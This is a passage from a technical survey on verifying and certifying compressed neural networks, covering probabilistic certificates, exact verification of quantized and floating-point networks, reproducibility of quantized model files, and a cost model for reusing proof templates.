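The comparison also leaves out the time to certify the original network. A developer who needs a certificate for only one compressed version would save time by certifying that version directly. Faster smoothing methods also reduce the time that reusing a certificate can save. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) replace most of the sampling with calculation, which cuts the compute per image by nearly a factor of ten without an earlier certificate.

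### The certificate covers the smoothed classifier

A certified radius limits only how the majority vote over noisy copies of an image can change. It doesn't guarantee the bare network's answer on any particular image, so an attacker who stays within the radius may still fool that network. The bare network can also be much less accurate than the smoothed classifier. In the experiments by Ugare, Suresh and colleagues, the ResNet-50 trained for σ = 1 classified 9.6% of the test images correctly on its own and 48.8% when smoothed.

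A device therefore has to run the compressed network on many noisy copies of the input for every answer to benefit from the certificate. This uses much of the computing time that compression was meant to save, although the memory savings remain. The certificate gives no guarantee for changes beyond the radius, or for changes such as rotations that move many pixels a long way.

### SimCert: a share of the inputs

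SimCert, a tool by Li and colleagues, also gives a probabilistic certificate that a compressed network behaves like the original, but here the randomness is in the input. SimCert assumes that inputs are spread evenly over a region around a reference image, and it certifies that the two networks' outputs differ by at most ε on at least a share γ of that region. Li and colleagues call γ a confidence level, which is misleading because SimCert draws no samples, so its certificate has no sampling error. If γ = 99.99%, the outputs may differ by more than ε on up to one input in 10,000.

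SimCert tracks the difference between the networks layer by layer, much as NeuroDiff does, to obtain lower and upper limits on the output difference that are linear in the input. It then bounds how often a random input pushes either limit past ε. For such bounds, an earlier tool, PROVEN, used Hoeffding's inequality, which accounts only for the range of each input. SimCert uses Bernstein's inequality, which also accounts for the variance. This gives a tighter bound when the variance is low, as it tends to be for the difference between two similar networks.

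Li and colleagues give an example with a single input x between −1 and 1, limits of 0.09x − 0.45 and 0.03x + 0.40, and ε = 0.5. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees a share of 13.9% and Bernstein's 23.6%. Both are far too low, because the outputs are certain to stay within ε on at least 77.8% of the interval. The upper limit never exceeds 0.43, and the lower one falls below −0.5 only where x is below −0.56. SimCert needs an inequality because the exact share is harder to compute with many inputs, but the inequality can guarantee less than half the share that the linear limits prove.

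SimCert replaces each pruned neuron with a constant zero, so the difference between the two networks at that neuron is the original neuron's entire output. All other weights stay the same and introduce no further error, so SimCert only has to track how the missing outputs affect later layers. This shortcut assumes that the network was not retrained after pruning. If it was, the calculation must also include the changes to the remaining weights.

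The test on pruned networks used a CIFAR-10 classifier with five layers of 2,048 neurons, and let 30 randomly chosen pixels vary. The table gives the radius up to which each method could certify similarity, where "every input" refers to NeuroDiff's worst-case bound:

| Pruned | ε | Every input | 99.99%, Hoeffding | 99.99%, SimCert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.015 | 0.460 | 0.467 | 0.500 |
| 5% | 0.075 | 0.310 | 0.330 | 0.372 |
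| 10% | 0.1 | 0.299 | 0.324 | 0.350 |
| 15% | 0.12 | 0.368 | 0.401 | 0.439 |

The radius grows again at 15% only because the permitted difference ε is larger. In each row, allowing the networks to differ by more than ε on one input in 10,000 enlarged the radius by 9% to 20%. That is a modest gain for a guarantee that no longer covers every input, particularly if an attacker chooses the inputs. Even without an attacker, camera images are not spread evenly over a box of pixel values, so the share of real inputs on which the networks differ by more than ε could be larger or smaller than 0.01%.

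SimCert's advantage over Hoeffding's inequality was greater on MNIST, where it raised the radius at 99.99% from 0.021 to 0.032 for a network with three layers of 1,024 neurons. On the 45 ACAS Xu networks, it consistently gave narrower bounds on the share, most clearly for the strictest limit, ε = 0.01.

### Language models

Li and colleagues leave transformers, the networks behind language models, to future work, and the IRS experiments used only residual networks. Smoothing itself has already been applied to language models. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses it because it treats the model as a black box, whereas several other kinds of certificate are difficult to scale. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies it to models that generate text, by sorting their responses into classes such as harmful and harmless. The p − ζ argument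 would hold for a quantized version of such a model, since it depends only on the classes of the original and quantized models on the same noisy inputs, but how small ζ would be is an open question.

*Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models* (Eamaz and Soltanalian, 2026) comes closest to certificate transfer in language models. It identifies weights in a model's last layer that can be set to zero or flipped in sign, in any combination, without changing the predicted next word for any context on a fixed list. The test resembles the margin rule. For each context, it adds up how far all the permitted changes together could lower the winning word's score and raise a rival's. The total must stay below the gap between the two scores.

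Eamaz and Soltanalian reused such a set after further compression. In a binary-weight version of GPT-2, 50,623 weights in the last layer could change sign freely on 23,735 contexts. They then quantized the model's cache, which stores intermediate results for the earlier words of a text. The entire set remained valid with 8-bit storage, and a subset of 38,783 weights (77%) was valid for all five cache formats they tried.

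For new text, the guarantee is statistical. On OLMoE-1B-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, the set contained 27,550 weights. With an 8-bit cache, some permitted combination could have changed a required prediction on 4 of 8,192 fresh text beginnings. This gives an upper bound of 0.22% on the probability that such a change is possible for new text of the same kind. On SmolLM2-1.7B, the bounds were 0.12% and 0.29% for two cache formats. These are strong results for models of this size, but they only compare each model before and after the changes to its last layer, with all other weights fixed. They don't bound the effect of quantizing the cache.

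Another group, *conformal* methods, uses labelled examples to set a threshold, for instance on how confident a model must be before it answers, so that the error rate stays below a chosen limit on similar data. These methods set a new threshold after compression instead of transferring the old one. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) warns that quantization can invalidate a threshold set at full precision. With thresholds set anew at each precision, the error rate of three language models stayed below 10% at 16, 8 and 4 bits. *Calibration-Preserving Pruning* (2026) likewise sets the threshold on fresh data after pruning. Setting a threshold takes only one pass over the examples, so reusing the old one would save little computation.

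Other certificates, called *PAC-Bayes* bounds, limit a model's average error on new data. The model is compressed before the bound is computed, because these bounds are tighter for models with a short description and quantization shortens the description. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) obtained meaningful bounds for LLaMA models of up to 70 billion parameters, quantized to between 2 and 4 bits per weight. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out that such bounds need not hold for the original models. The bounds can be quite tight. In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026), one 8-billion-parameter model with quantized add-on weights had a test error of 15.1% and a bound of 17.8%. But with the most common kind of add-on, the bound was an uninformative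 100% for every model.

Developers often rely on a weaker argument, that the compressed model scores about as well as the original on a benchmark. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a drop in score is larger than chance would explain, counting only the questions that exactly one of the two models answers correctly. Even without a significant drop, the models may still differ, because the benchmark may have been too small to detect the difference.

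Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, instead asks how many questions it takes to certify that two accuracies differ by less than m. If the models differ in correctness on a share d of the questions, and their true accuracies are equal, the number for 95% confidence and an 80% chance of success is about

$$n=\left(\frac{2.49\,\sqrt{d}}{m}\right)^2.$$

As with ζ, less disagreement means fewer samples are needed. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, d is typically 0.14, so certifying a difference below two percentage points takes 2,164 questions. Treating the two runs as unrelated would require 7,727.

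Singh also examined 1,707 published comparisons of compressed and original models with 1.3 to 405 billion parameters. The median change in accuracy was 2.2 percentage points because most gains and losses cancelled out, but the models differed in correctness on a median of 12% of the questions. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. Equal accuracy is therefore not enough to show that a guarantee about any particular input still holds after compression.

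## Verifying the compressed network in the arithmetic it runs on

All the methods so far carry something over from the original network. Giacobbe and colleagues set the old proof aside because most verifiers analyze an ideal function on the real numbers, while a vehicle or medical device runs a program that rounds its results to a limited number of digits. If the two differ on even one input in a region, a proof about the function doesn't guarantee that the program is safe there. The alternative is to verify the quantized network exactly, including every rounding step.

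### What an integer neuron computes

As the first section described, an integer neuron adds up products of integers, scales the sum down, rounds it and clamps the result. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, by Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, uses a version of this arithmetic that divides by a power of two and always rounds down.

In query A of the toy network, x₁ lies between 0 and 0.1 and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.4. If the device stores inputs in units of 0.01, x₁ becomes an integer from 0 to 10 and x₂ an integer from 30 to 40. The sum for x₃ = 5x₁ + 5x₂ then lies between 150 and 250. Dividing by 16 and rounding down gives an integer from 9 to 15. Each unit of this result stands for 0.16, so the neuron's output lies between 1.44 and 2.40, whereas the real-valued neuron's output lies between 1.5 and 2.5.

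The sum can also overflow. Two products of 127 × 127 add up to 32,258, which just fits into a signed 16-bit integer. A third product raises the sum to 48,387, and hardware that drops the excess bits stores −17,149 instead. Giacobbe and colleagues rule this out by giving every sum enough bits. A product of two 8-bit numbers needs 16 bits, and adding 784 of them takes about 11 more, so a 32-bit sum is safe.

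Linear programming is very inefficient for an 8-bit neuron, whose output has 256 flat steps where a ReLU has two straight pieces. Giacobbe and colleagues instead translate the whole network, including its additions, shifts and clamps, into a formula about individual bits. They pass it to Boolector, a solver for such formulas, which makes the method sound and complete for the integer program.

### More bits are not always safer

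If robustness only ever got worse with coarser rounding, a proof for a coarse network would also cover every finer one. The tiny network from the first section, which is robust with one or three fractional bits but not with two, is a counterexample. One of its two scores is simply the input. The other is a constant that the network computes in four steps, cutting off any digits that don't fit:

| Step | Exact | 3 bits | 2 bits | 1 bit |
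|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 × 3/2 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| 1 minus the result | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| times 3/2 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| times 8 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

With one bit, the first rounding error makes the value too small, and the subtraction then makes the result too large. With two bits, the only rounding error comes after the subtraction, so the result is too small.

Suppose the input is 1.5 and an attacker can change it by up to 1. The original input is below the constant whether the constant is 2, 3 or 4. The attacker can raise the input to 2.5, which is above the two-bit network's constant of 2 but still below 3 and 4, so only the two-bit network is vulnerable. If the input is instead 4.5 and can change by up to 2, it starts above the constant in every version. The attacker can lower it to 2.5, which is still above 2 but below 3 and 4, so only the two-bit network is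 robust. Neither a proof nor an attack therefore transfers reliably to a finer or coarser version of the network.

### How often the real-valued verdict was wrong

Giacobbe and colleagues also measured how often this happens in practice. They trained an MNIST classifier with hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons, quantized it to between 6 and 10 bits, and let every pixel change by one or two of its 255 grey levels. For 244 images, they obtained exact results at every precision and compared them with those of Reluplex, a complete verifier that treats the network as real-valued:

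| Bits | Robust only in the original | Robust only when quantized | Accuracy | Robust images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 25.0% | 3.3% | 73.4% | 69.7% |
| 7 | 6.6% | 1.6% | 91.8% | 86.5% |
| 8 | 2.9% | 0.4% | 92.2% | 88.9% |
| 9 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 94.3% | 91.4% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 95.5% | 91.4% |
| Original | – | – | 94.7% | 91.4% |

With 6 bits, the real-valued robustness proof was false for the quantized network on a quarter of the images. But that network misclassified more than a quarter of the images even without an attack, so most of these failures are probably ordinary errors that a simple accuracy test would have revealed. The networks with 9 and 10 bits give a stronger reason for exact verification, because they were about as accurate as the original, yet the proof failed for one image in 244.

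Accuracy tests can also miss changes in other properties. Giacobbe and colleagues trained a second network to predict students' maths scores from personal details, and computed how far its predictions could differ for two students who differ only in gender. The maximum was 15 points with 9 or 10 bits and 22 points with 6 bits, although the average test error stayed between 4.1 and 4.6 points. A proof that the difference never exceeds 15 points would not hold for the 6-bit version.

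These exact answers were slow to compute. The median check took 18 minutes with 6 bits, 3.7 hours with 8 and almost 9 hours with 10, roughly doubling with each bit. To reach even these times, Giacobbe and colleagues encoded each neuron's sum as a balanced tree, which gives the same integer result as adding the products one after another, as hardware usually does. Without this change, every network with more than 6 bits exceeded the 16-hour limit.

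### Making exact verification faster

Henzinger and colleagues reduced the time considerably by running a box analysis before the solver. The boxes show which parts of a clamp a neuron can reach, so the formula can leave out the rest. They also show how many bits each value needs. A third improvement was to reuse multiplications. For example, once the formula contains 3x, it can express 6x as 3x shifted left by one bit.

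They tested this on a 6-bit MNIST network with the same layer sizes. The earlier encoding, run with the better of two solver configurations, is the baseline:

| Grey levels a pixel can change | Images | Solved by the baseline | Solved with the improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 92 | 99 |
| 2 | 99 | 20 | 94 |
| 3 | 96 | 2 | 71 |
| 4 | 97 | 1 | 54 |

The median time per solved image fell from 2,798 seconds to 5. The actual speedup is larger, because the baseline solved mainly the easiest images.

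Nearly all the gain came from simplifying the clamps. Without that step, the solver settled only 88 of the 391 images, down from 318, while leaving out either of the other two encoding techniques reduced the total by at most three. A clamp that the analysis can resolve in advance plays the same role as a stable neuron in a ReLU network. These results are for a network with only 106 neurons after the input and a change of 4 grey levels, which is small compared with the ε = 0.1 (about 25 grey levels) of many earlier experiments.

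### Is exact verification harder in theory?

The PSPACE-hardness proof from the first section relies on numbers far wider than the 8 or 16 bits that real devices use, so it doesn't show that verification in those devices' integer arithmetic is fundamentally harder than for real-valued ReLU networks, where the problem is NP-complete. The description of a problem can give a width of about a million bits in just seven digits, so the numbers can be exponentially longer than the description. Henzinger and colleagues use this width to store the complete truth table of a logical variable in a single neuron.

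Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) show in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* that verification is NP-complete when the network's weights already belong to a fixed number format, both for linear specifications and for specifications about individual bits. The problem is in NP because a counterexample is an input with a modest number of bits, which anyone can check by running the network once.

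Alsmann and colleagues attribute the jump to PSPACE to the richer specification language, not to quantization. Their own theorem suggests that the jump also depends on the very wide numbers, because bit-level specifications remain in NP when the precision is fixed. For an int8 network, worst-case complexity is therefore no reason to prefer the real-valued problem. The practical gap exists because solvers have much better methods for two straight pieces than for 256 steps.

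### One-bit networks with checked proofs

Exact verification works best for the most extreme quantization. In a *binarized* network, every weight is 1 or −1 and every neuron outputs 0 or 1, so a neuron's output depends only on whether enough conditions on its inputs hold. For example, x₄ might be 1 exactly when at least two of the conditions "x₁ is 1", "x₂ is 0" and "x₃ is 1" hold. A SAT solver can handle these counting rules without rounding.

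Ordinary SAT solvers first have to break each counting condition into simple clauses, which can produce millions of clauses for a few hundred neurons. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, by Yang, Tan and colleagues (SAT 2025), presents a solver that works with the counting conditions directly. The solver also writes out a proof, and a separate, formally verified checker confirms each step, so nobody has to trust the solver. This is useful because Yang and colleagues found a bug in their own solver while building the pipeline.

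The evaluation covered two kinds of query. The first is whether any input within a given distance changes the network's answer. When none did, the pipeline produced a fully checked proof for 99% of the queries, compared with 62% for the best earlier method, and was nine times faster. The second is how many inputs change the answer. For these queries, the share of certified results rose from 4% to 86%, and the pipeline was 218 times faster. The count is approximate, with a stated error factor and probability of failure.

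Henzinger and colleagues point out that binarized networks are uncommon in practice. Developers also train them with one-bit neurons from the start, so there may be no original proof to reuse.

### Choosing a precision that preserves the proof

*Sound Mixed Fixed-Point Quantization of Neural Networks* (Lohar, Jeangoudoux and colleagues, 2023) describes how to choose a number format for neural controllers, for instance in vehicles, that can't invalidate an existing safety proof. Exact verification, by contrast, works with a format that has already been chosen. A safety proof for a controller usually treats the network as real-valued but allows a small error in its output, because sensors are noisy anyway. The paper's tool, Aster, chooses the number of bits for each operation so that the total rounding error stays within that allowance.

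Aster works with fixed-point numbers, which are integers with an agreed position for the binary point. It first computes the range of every value with intervals, which determines how many bits are needed before the point. For example, an input between −0.6 and 9.55 needs five bits, including the sign. If the word has 32 bits, 27 remain for the fraction, and cutting off any further bits causes an error of at most 2⁻²⁷. Aster then solves a mixed-integer program to find the smallest total number of bits that keeps the output error within the tolerance and prevents overflow even when rounding errors increase the values.

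One test used a controller with 500 hidden neurons that steers a simple model of a car. For a tolerance of 0.001, Aster took just under 50 seconds and assigned each operation between 18 and 34 bits. Daisy, a general tool for choosing precision, took more than 2.7 hours. On a programmable chip, Aster's controller took 27 clock cycles per run and Daisy's took 178.

This reverses the approach of bounding the difference for a finished compressed network, because the developer fixes δ first and the old proof remains usable by construction. Lohar and colleagues designed Aster for continuous outputs, but the same idea should work for a classifier with a proved margin m if the tolerance is below m/2. The drawback is that even the smallest format in the example is more than twice as wide as int8, because the error bound has to cover every possible input.

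### Floating-point proofs can fail too

Uncompressed networks have the same problem, because floating-point hardware also rounds. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits. The sum 16,777,216 + 1 would need 25, so it rounds back to 16,777,216, and subtracting 16,777,216 then gives 0. If the subtraction comes first, the result is 1. The order of additions therefore affects the output, and that order varies with the processor, the software library and even the number of images the device processes at once.

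In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) showed that such small differences can falsify a proof. They used MIPVerify, a verifier designed to be complete, on small convolutional networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. They darkened test images until the verifier only just accepted them as robust, then searched the certified region for inputs that the running program misclassified. They tested 64 images with each of five ways of computing a convolution, and found such an input in 82 of the 320 cases. The fastest but least accurate method failed on 32 of the 64 images, while matrix multiplication on the same graphics card failed on 8.

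The cases were deliberately extreme, with almost no margin left. CROWN, an incomplete verifier, proved 29 of the 32 original MNIST images robust but none of the darkened ones, because its imprecision acted as a safety margin. However, imprecision doesn't always prevent false proofs, and Jia and Rinard also constructed a network for which CROWN gave one. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports failures on unaltered test images too, with misclassified inputs inside the certified radius.

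*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) gives a better idea of how much this matters for ordinary networks. The certifier it tests bounds how quickly the margin can shrink as the input moves. The certifier calculates exactly and has a formal correctness proof, so any false certificate must come from rounding in the network. Murray found false certificates near decision boundaries for all three image classifiers, but only at radii of about 0.000002 or less, whereas people normally certify radii of 0.14 to 0.3. In 16-bit floating point, the radii with false certificates grew to between 0.0004 and 0.009. A search around ordinary test images at the normal radii found no failures.

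The result changed when Murray assumed that an attacker controls the weights. Murray altered the MNIST network so that rounding errors became about a million times larger while its real-valued behaviour stayed almost the same. The altered network was still 98.33% accurate, and the certifier accepted 9,549 of 10,000 test images at the normal radius. For 24 of them, the search found a misclassified image inside the certified region. On a CIFAR-10 network altered in the same way, at least 7.9% of the certificates were false.

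### Networks that depend on the order of addition

Szász and colleagues go further by building networks whose behaviour changes completely in some environments. They modified an MNIST classifier by adding neurons whose output depends on the precision or the order of the additions. One of these networks classified 98.11% of the test images correctly when a graphics card processed ten images at a time, but only 0.11% when it processed them one at a time, even though the weights and the real-valued function were the same.

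A practically sound verifier should not certify such a network. Szász and colleagues ran ten configurations of eight well-known verifiers, and none detected the network that reacts to precision or the hardest to detect of the three that react to order. DeepZ, the verifier that FANC uses, detected the other two that react to order, probably because its intervals are slightly wider than necessary. The hardest network behaved normally in all eight environments they tried, but it could behave differently in others.

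Interval propagation is sound for the deployed network if it adds the numbers in the same order and with the same rounding as the device. If the order is unknown or changes from run to run, the verifier would have to find the order that gives the most extreme result. Szász and colleagues suspect that this problem is NP-hard, and they conclude that a practically sound verifier will need strong assumptions about the environment.

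Integers avoid this problem because, without overflow, integer addition gives the same result in any order. Jia and Rinard therefore suggest quantization as a remedy, and Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as a promising alternative. So an exact proof for an int8 network can be more reliable than the proof for the floating-point original, provided every device rounds and clamps the same way.

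Exact verification of floating-point programs is still immature. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports results for eight general program verifiers on 912 tasks. In the basic setting, the verifier ESBMC solved 162 tasks without a mistake and ran out of time or memory on the rest. CBMC solved 371 correctly but reported 121 violations that didn't exist. PeSCo wrongly declared 10 programs safe.

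### What FANC's certificates leave out

Ugare and colleagues verified the quantized weights in floating point, so their certificates don't cover integer hardware. Even on a floating-point device, the guarantee depends on how DeepZ handles rounding and on the order in which the device adds numbers.

Rounding error on the device matters most for queries with a very small margin. The template check can accept such queries because it requires only that the margin is positive at every point of the template, and FANC's search looks for the largest region that still verifies. Queries usually lie well inside that region, so most will have a comfortable margin, but a match doesn't show its size. A transfer method that also stored each template's margin would let the developer check whether it exceeds the device's rounding error.

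### Which file does a certificate cover?

Even "the 4-bit version of this model" can refer to several networks. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, studied language models in GGUF, a file format that people use to run quantized models on their own computers. They quantized the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on an Apple computer and on a Linux computer with a different type of processor, using the same software version and settings. The resulting files differed for three of the four quantization formats they tried.

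The difference arises in the search for the scale of each block of weights. Some processors can calculate a·b + c with one rounding at the end, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. When two scales are almost equally good, the difference in rounding can change which one the program chooses, and therefore the weights it stores. Turning off the combined operation with one compiler setting made all four formats identical on the two computers. It changed *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, by only 0.06%.

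Users can't normally tell which build they have. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most-downloaded GGUF repositories in August 2026, and none recorded the build environment. They also tried to reproduce eight published files from four repositories, and succeeded for one using only the published information. Seven of the eight matched bit for bit on one type of processor once they added the compiler setting and the exact format of every part of the model. Recomputing the calibration data, which the program uses to identify the most important weights, gave slightly different values and changed 141 of 335 parts of one model.

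A verifier reads the weights from a particular file, so a certificate should identify that file by a cryptographic hash, not by the model's name and format. It should also state which arithmetic it assumes, as Jia and Rinard recommend. The interval networks of Wei and Liu could in principle cover every honest build with one proof. But changing a stored 4-bit code moves the weight by at least a full step, so the intervals would have to be wide. Language models are also far too large for this kind of verification.

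### Including rounding in a reusable proof

None of these failures rules out reuse, because the two conditions for a template, containment and validity, apply to any prefix and suffix, including ones that compute with integers. The verifier only has to recheck the template in the arithmetic the compressed network runs on.

In the toy network, the template after the ReLU allows h₃ from 0.5 to 3.5 and h₄ from 0 to 1. On the integer device, where one unit stands for 0.16, these ranges become the integers 4 to 21 and 0 to 6. Query A produces 9 to 15 for h₃ and 0 for h₄, which is still inside the template. The margin was 2h₃ − h₄ + 0.5, and the bias of 0.5 becomes 3 units. If the last layer doesn't round again, the smallest margin on the template is 2 × 4 − 6 + 3 = 5 units, or 0.8. This is positive, so the template is valid for the integer network too. The margin is larger than the real-valued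 network's 0.5 because the device can't represent the template's worst corner, where h₃ = 0.5 and h₄ = 1.

Box propagation is enough for this check because rounding down and clamping never reverse the order of two numbers. It is less precise than zonotopes, although the upper clamp also makes tighter linear shapes less effective. Debbas and colleagues' zonotopes, which include rounding and clamping, might recover some of the lost precision. FANC's experiments didn't test either combination.

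Stored contradictions can also tolerate some rounding. In the example with three hidden neurons, the core "2 on" led to h₃ ≤ −0.6, which is impossible. If a device rounds each neuron's output down by less than r, h₁ can be up to r smaller than the proof assumed, and the bound becomes h₃ ≤ −0.6 + r. Rounding h₂ down only strengthens the contradiction. The contradiction still holds for any r below 0.6, as long as no neuron reaches the upper clamp and the last layer is exact.

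For floating point, a simple bound covers every order of addition. In a sum of n products, each product passes through at most n roundings: one for the multiplication and at most n − 1 for the additions. If each rounding changes a value by at most a fraction u, the total error is at most about

$$n\,u\sum_i |w_i x_i|.$$

This assumes that no value overflows or becomes too small to represent accurately, and that the software computes the sum this way. The fastest convolution in Jia and Rinard's test computes the sum differently, so it would need its own bound.

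For a neuron with 200 inputs between 0 and 1 and weights with an average size of 0.05, the sum in the formula is at most 10. In 32-bit floating point, u is about 0.00000006 and the error is at most about 0.0001. A template can easily leave room for an error of that size. If the device also adds in 16-bit floating point, u is about 0.0005 and the bound grows to about 1, which would break most proofs.

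The same bound would have kept a verifier from producing false proofs about the order-dependent networks. For a sum of 500 terms that includes 16,777,216 and −16,777,216, it allows for a rounding error of about 1,000 in 32-bit arithmetic, so the verifier would return "unknown". Safely overestimating the error takes very little computation, even though finding the order that gives the most extreme result may be NP-hard.

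Murray's certifier shows that this approach can work for whole networks. It keeps the real-valued bound on how quickly the margin can shrink and adds a separate bound on how far the floating-point outputs can drift anywhere in the region. The certificate holds only if the margin exceeds the possible shrinkage and drift combined. An old robustness proof could be used in the same way, with the proof supplying the margin and the rounding bound supplying the δ for the margin rule.

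The additional requirement removed few certificates on four of the five kinds of data that Murray tested. It removed more on CIFAR-10, but measuring the network in higher precision before deployment recovered most of them. Each check took milliseconds, and the checks rejected every false certificate that the earlier search had found. In its standard form, GPUPoly, an existing verifier that also accounts for floating-point rounding, certified almost nothing on four of five image networks because its rounding allowances were too large. Murray's method covers only changes measured by Euclidean distance in fully connected networks, and its computer-checked proof covers the theory but not the Python program that applies it.

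## When reusing templates saves time and when it does not

A template that passes its recheck gives a sound proof for the compressed network, but it is worth using only if it saves more time than it takes to make, recheck and match. Published results on this seem to conflict. FANC was up to 4.1 times faster than ordinary verification, whereas Das and colleagues found in August 2026 that templates often made verification slower. Ugare, Singh and Misailovic, who built FANC, also worked on the later study. A simple model of the time spent and saved explains much of the difference.

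### The cost model

Suppose that one image produces r queries on a network with L layers, and that pushing a query through one layer takes time ν. Ordinary verification then takes rLν. With m templates at layer k, the costs are:

- Making the templates takes λmLν, where λ is the number of complete verifier runs that one template requires.
- Pushing a query through the first k layers takes kν.
- Comparing a query with the templates takes ηm, where η is the time for one comparison.
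- A query that matches no template continues through the remaining layers, which takes (L − k)ν. If the coverage rate is ρ, this happens to a share 1 − ρ of the queries.

The total is λmLν + r(kν + ηm + (1 − ρ)(L − k)ν). Dividing the ordinary time by this total gives the speedup

$$S=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{\lambda m}{r}+\dfrac{\eta m}{L\nu}-\rho\,\dfrac{L-k}{L}}.$$

The two terms added to the 1 are overhead, and the subtracted term is the share of the work saved by template matches. Templates save time only if this share exceeds the sum of the two overhead terms.

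With a template at layer 2 of a seven-layer network and 94% coverage, matches save 0.94 × 5/7 = 0.67 of the work. The speedup would be 3.0 without overhead, and 2.3 if the overhead is 10% of the verification time without templates. With the same overhead and coverage close to zero, verification takes about 10% longer than without templates.

Solving for S = 1 gives the minimum coverage at which templates break even:

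$$\rho_{\min}=\left(\frac{\lambda m}{r}+\frac{\eta m}{L\nu}\right)\frac{L}{L-k}.$$

With an overhead of 0.1, templates at layer 2 save time only if they cover more than 14% of queries. At layer 6, where a match skips only one layer, they must cover more than 70%. Templates near the output usually do cover more queries.

The number of queries matters just as much. If a template takes seven verifier runs to make, it adds about 0.01 runs of overhead per query when it is used for 729 patch queries. For a single L∞ query, it adds all seven runs, which is more than any match could save.

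### Where the time goes in practice

The model assumes that all layers take equally long. Fischer and colleagues measured the actual costs for patch queries on their seven-layer MNIST network. In the table, every row except the last assumes that all queries match:

| Speedup with a template at layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal layers, no overhead | 7.00 | 3.50 | 2.33 | 1.75 |
| Measured layer times, no overhead | 4.57 | 2.90 | 2.13 | 1.69 |
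| Measured layer times and overhead | 3.75 | 2.51 | 1.92 | 1.56 |
| Achieved with the actual coverage | 1.08 | 1.83 | 1.72 | 1.49 |

These figures imply that the first layer takes about 22% of the total time, more than an equal one-seventh share, probably because it has 784 inputs and the others have 200. No template can save that time. At layer 2, making the template and matching it each add about 0.03 to the overhead.

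The measurements also explain most of the gap between the predicted speedup of 2.6 at layer 2 and the actual 1.8. Using the measured layer times lowers the prediction to 2.3, and including the overhead lowers it further to 2.0. Slow unmatched queries may explain the rest.

### One template set for several compressed networks

The model extends to n compressed networks that share the same templates. The verifier makes the templates once but has to recheck each of them on every compressed network, which means pushing it through the last L − k layers. If ρ is the average coverage by templates that pass the recheck, the speedup over all n networks is

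$$S_n=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{\lambda m}{nr}+\dfrac{m}{r}\,\dfrac{L-k}{L}+\dfrac{\eta m}{L\nu}-\rho\,\dfrac{L-k}{L}}.$$

Only the time spent making the templates shrinks per network as the number of compressed networks, n, grows. Ugare and colleagues leave the recheck out of their estimate because making a template takes much longer, typically 5 to 10 verifier runs. At layer 2 of seven, the rechecks take more total time than making the templates only when there are more than 7 to 14 compressed networks.

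Suppose there are 16 templates and 729 queries per network, λ is 7, matching adds 0.03 and coverage is 91%. The speedup is then 1.8 for one compressed network and 2.4 for ten. Sharing the templates among more networks cannot raise it above about 2.5.

Networks that the templates don't fit lower this figure. If three of the ten have no coverage, the average coverage falls to 64% and the speedup to 1.65. FANC's pruning experiment gave a similar result on the fully connected MNIST network, where three of the ten versions gained almost nothing from the templates and the overall speedup was 1.73.

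### Why a template must contain every unstable neuron

The model gives the coverage needed for template reuse to save time, but it does not predict how much coverage to expect. Das and colleagues explain coverage by looking at which neurons are stable.

Suppose a neuron's value just before the ReLU lies between −0.2 and 0.3 for some query. A template that contains this query must allow both −0.2 and 0.3, so the neuron is unstable in the template too. A template T that covers the queries Q₁, Q₂ and so on must therefore contain all of their unstable neurons:

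$$\bigcup_i \text{Unstable}(Q_i)\ \subseteq\ \text{Unstable}(T).$$

This makes the template harder to prove. In DeepZ, a neuron whose input ranges from −1 to 1 adds an error of up to 0.25 in either direction. If 40 such neurons feed into a neuron in the next layer with weights of 0.1, their errors can shift it by up to 1. Storing the template after the ReLU doesn't avoid the problem, because the template then has to span everything from 0 to the neuron's largest value, and this width carries over to the later layers.

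It therefore matters whether the same neurons are unstable in every query. Das and colleagues measure this with *jointly stable neurons*, the share of a layer's neurons that are stable in at least a fraction p of the queries.

Suppose a layer has five neurons and is checked on four queries. Three of the queries have one unstable neuron each, a different one every time, and the fourth has none. All five neurons are stable in at least three quarters of the queries, so joint stability is 100% at p = 0.75. Only two are stable in all four queries, so it falls to 40% at p = 1. A template for all four queries needs three unstable neurons, although no query has more than one. If the three queries shared the same unstable neuron, joint stability at p = 1 would be 80%, and the template would need only one unstable neuron.

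At p = 1, joint stability is an upper limit on the share of neurons that can be stable in a template for all the queries. The actual share could be lower, because a neuron that is always on in one query and always off in another is stable in both but unstable in the template. Das and colleagues never observed this.

Using more templates, each for fewer queries, would reduce the number of unstable neurons per template. But every template adds overhead, so a large set would cancel out the time saved.

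### How coverage depends on training, depth and data

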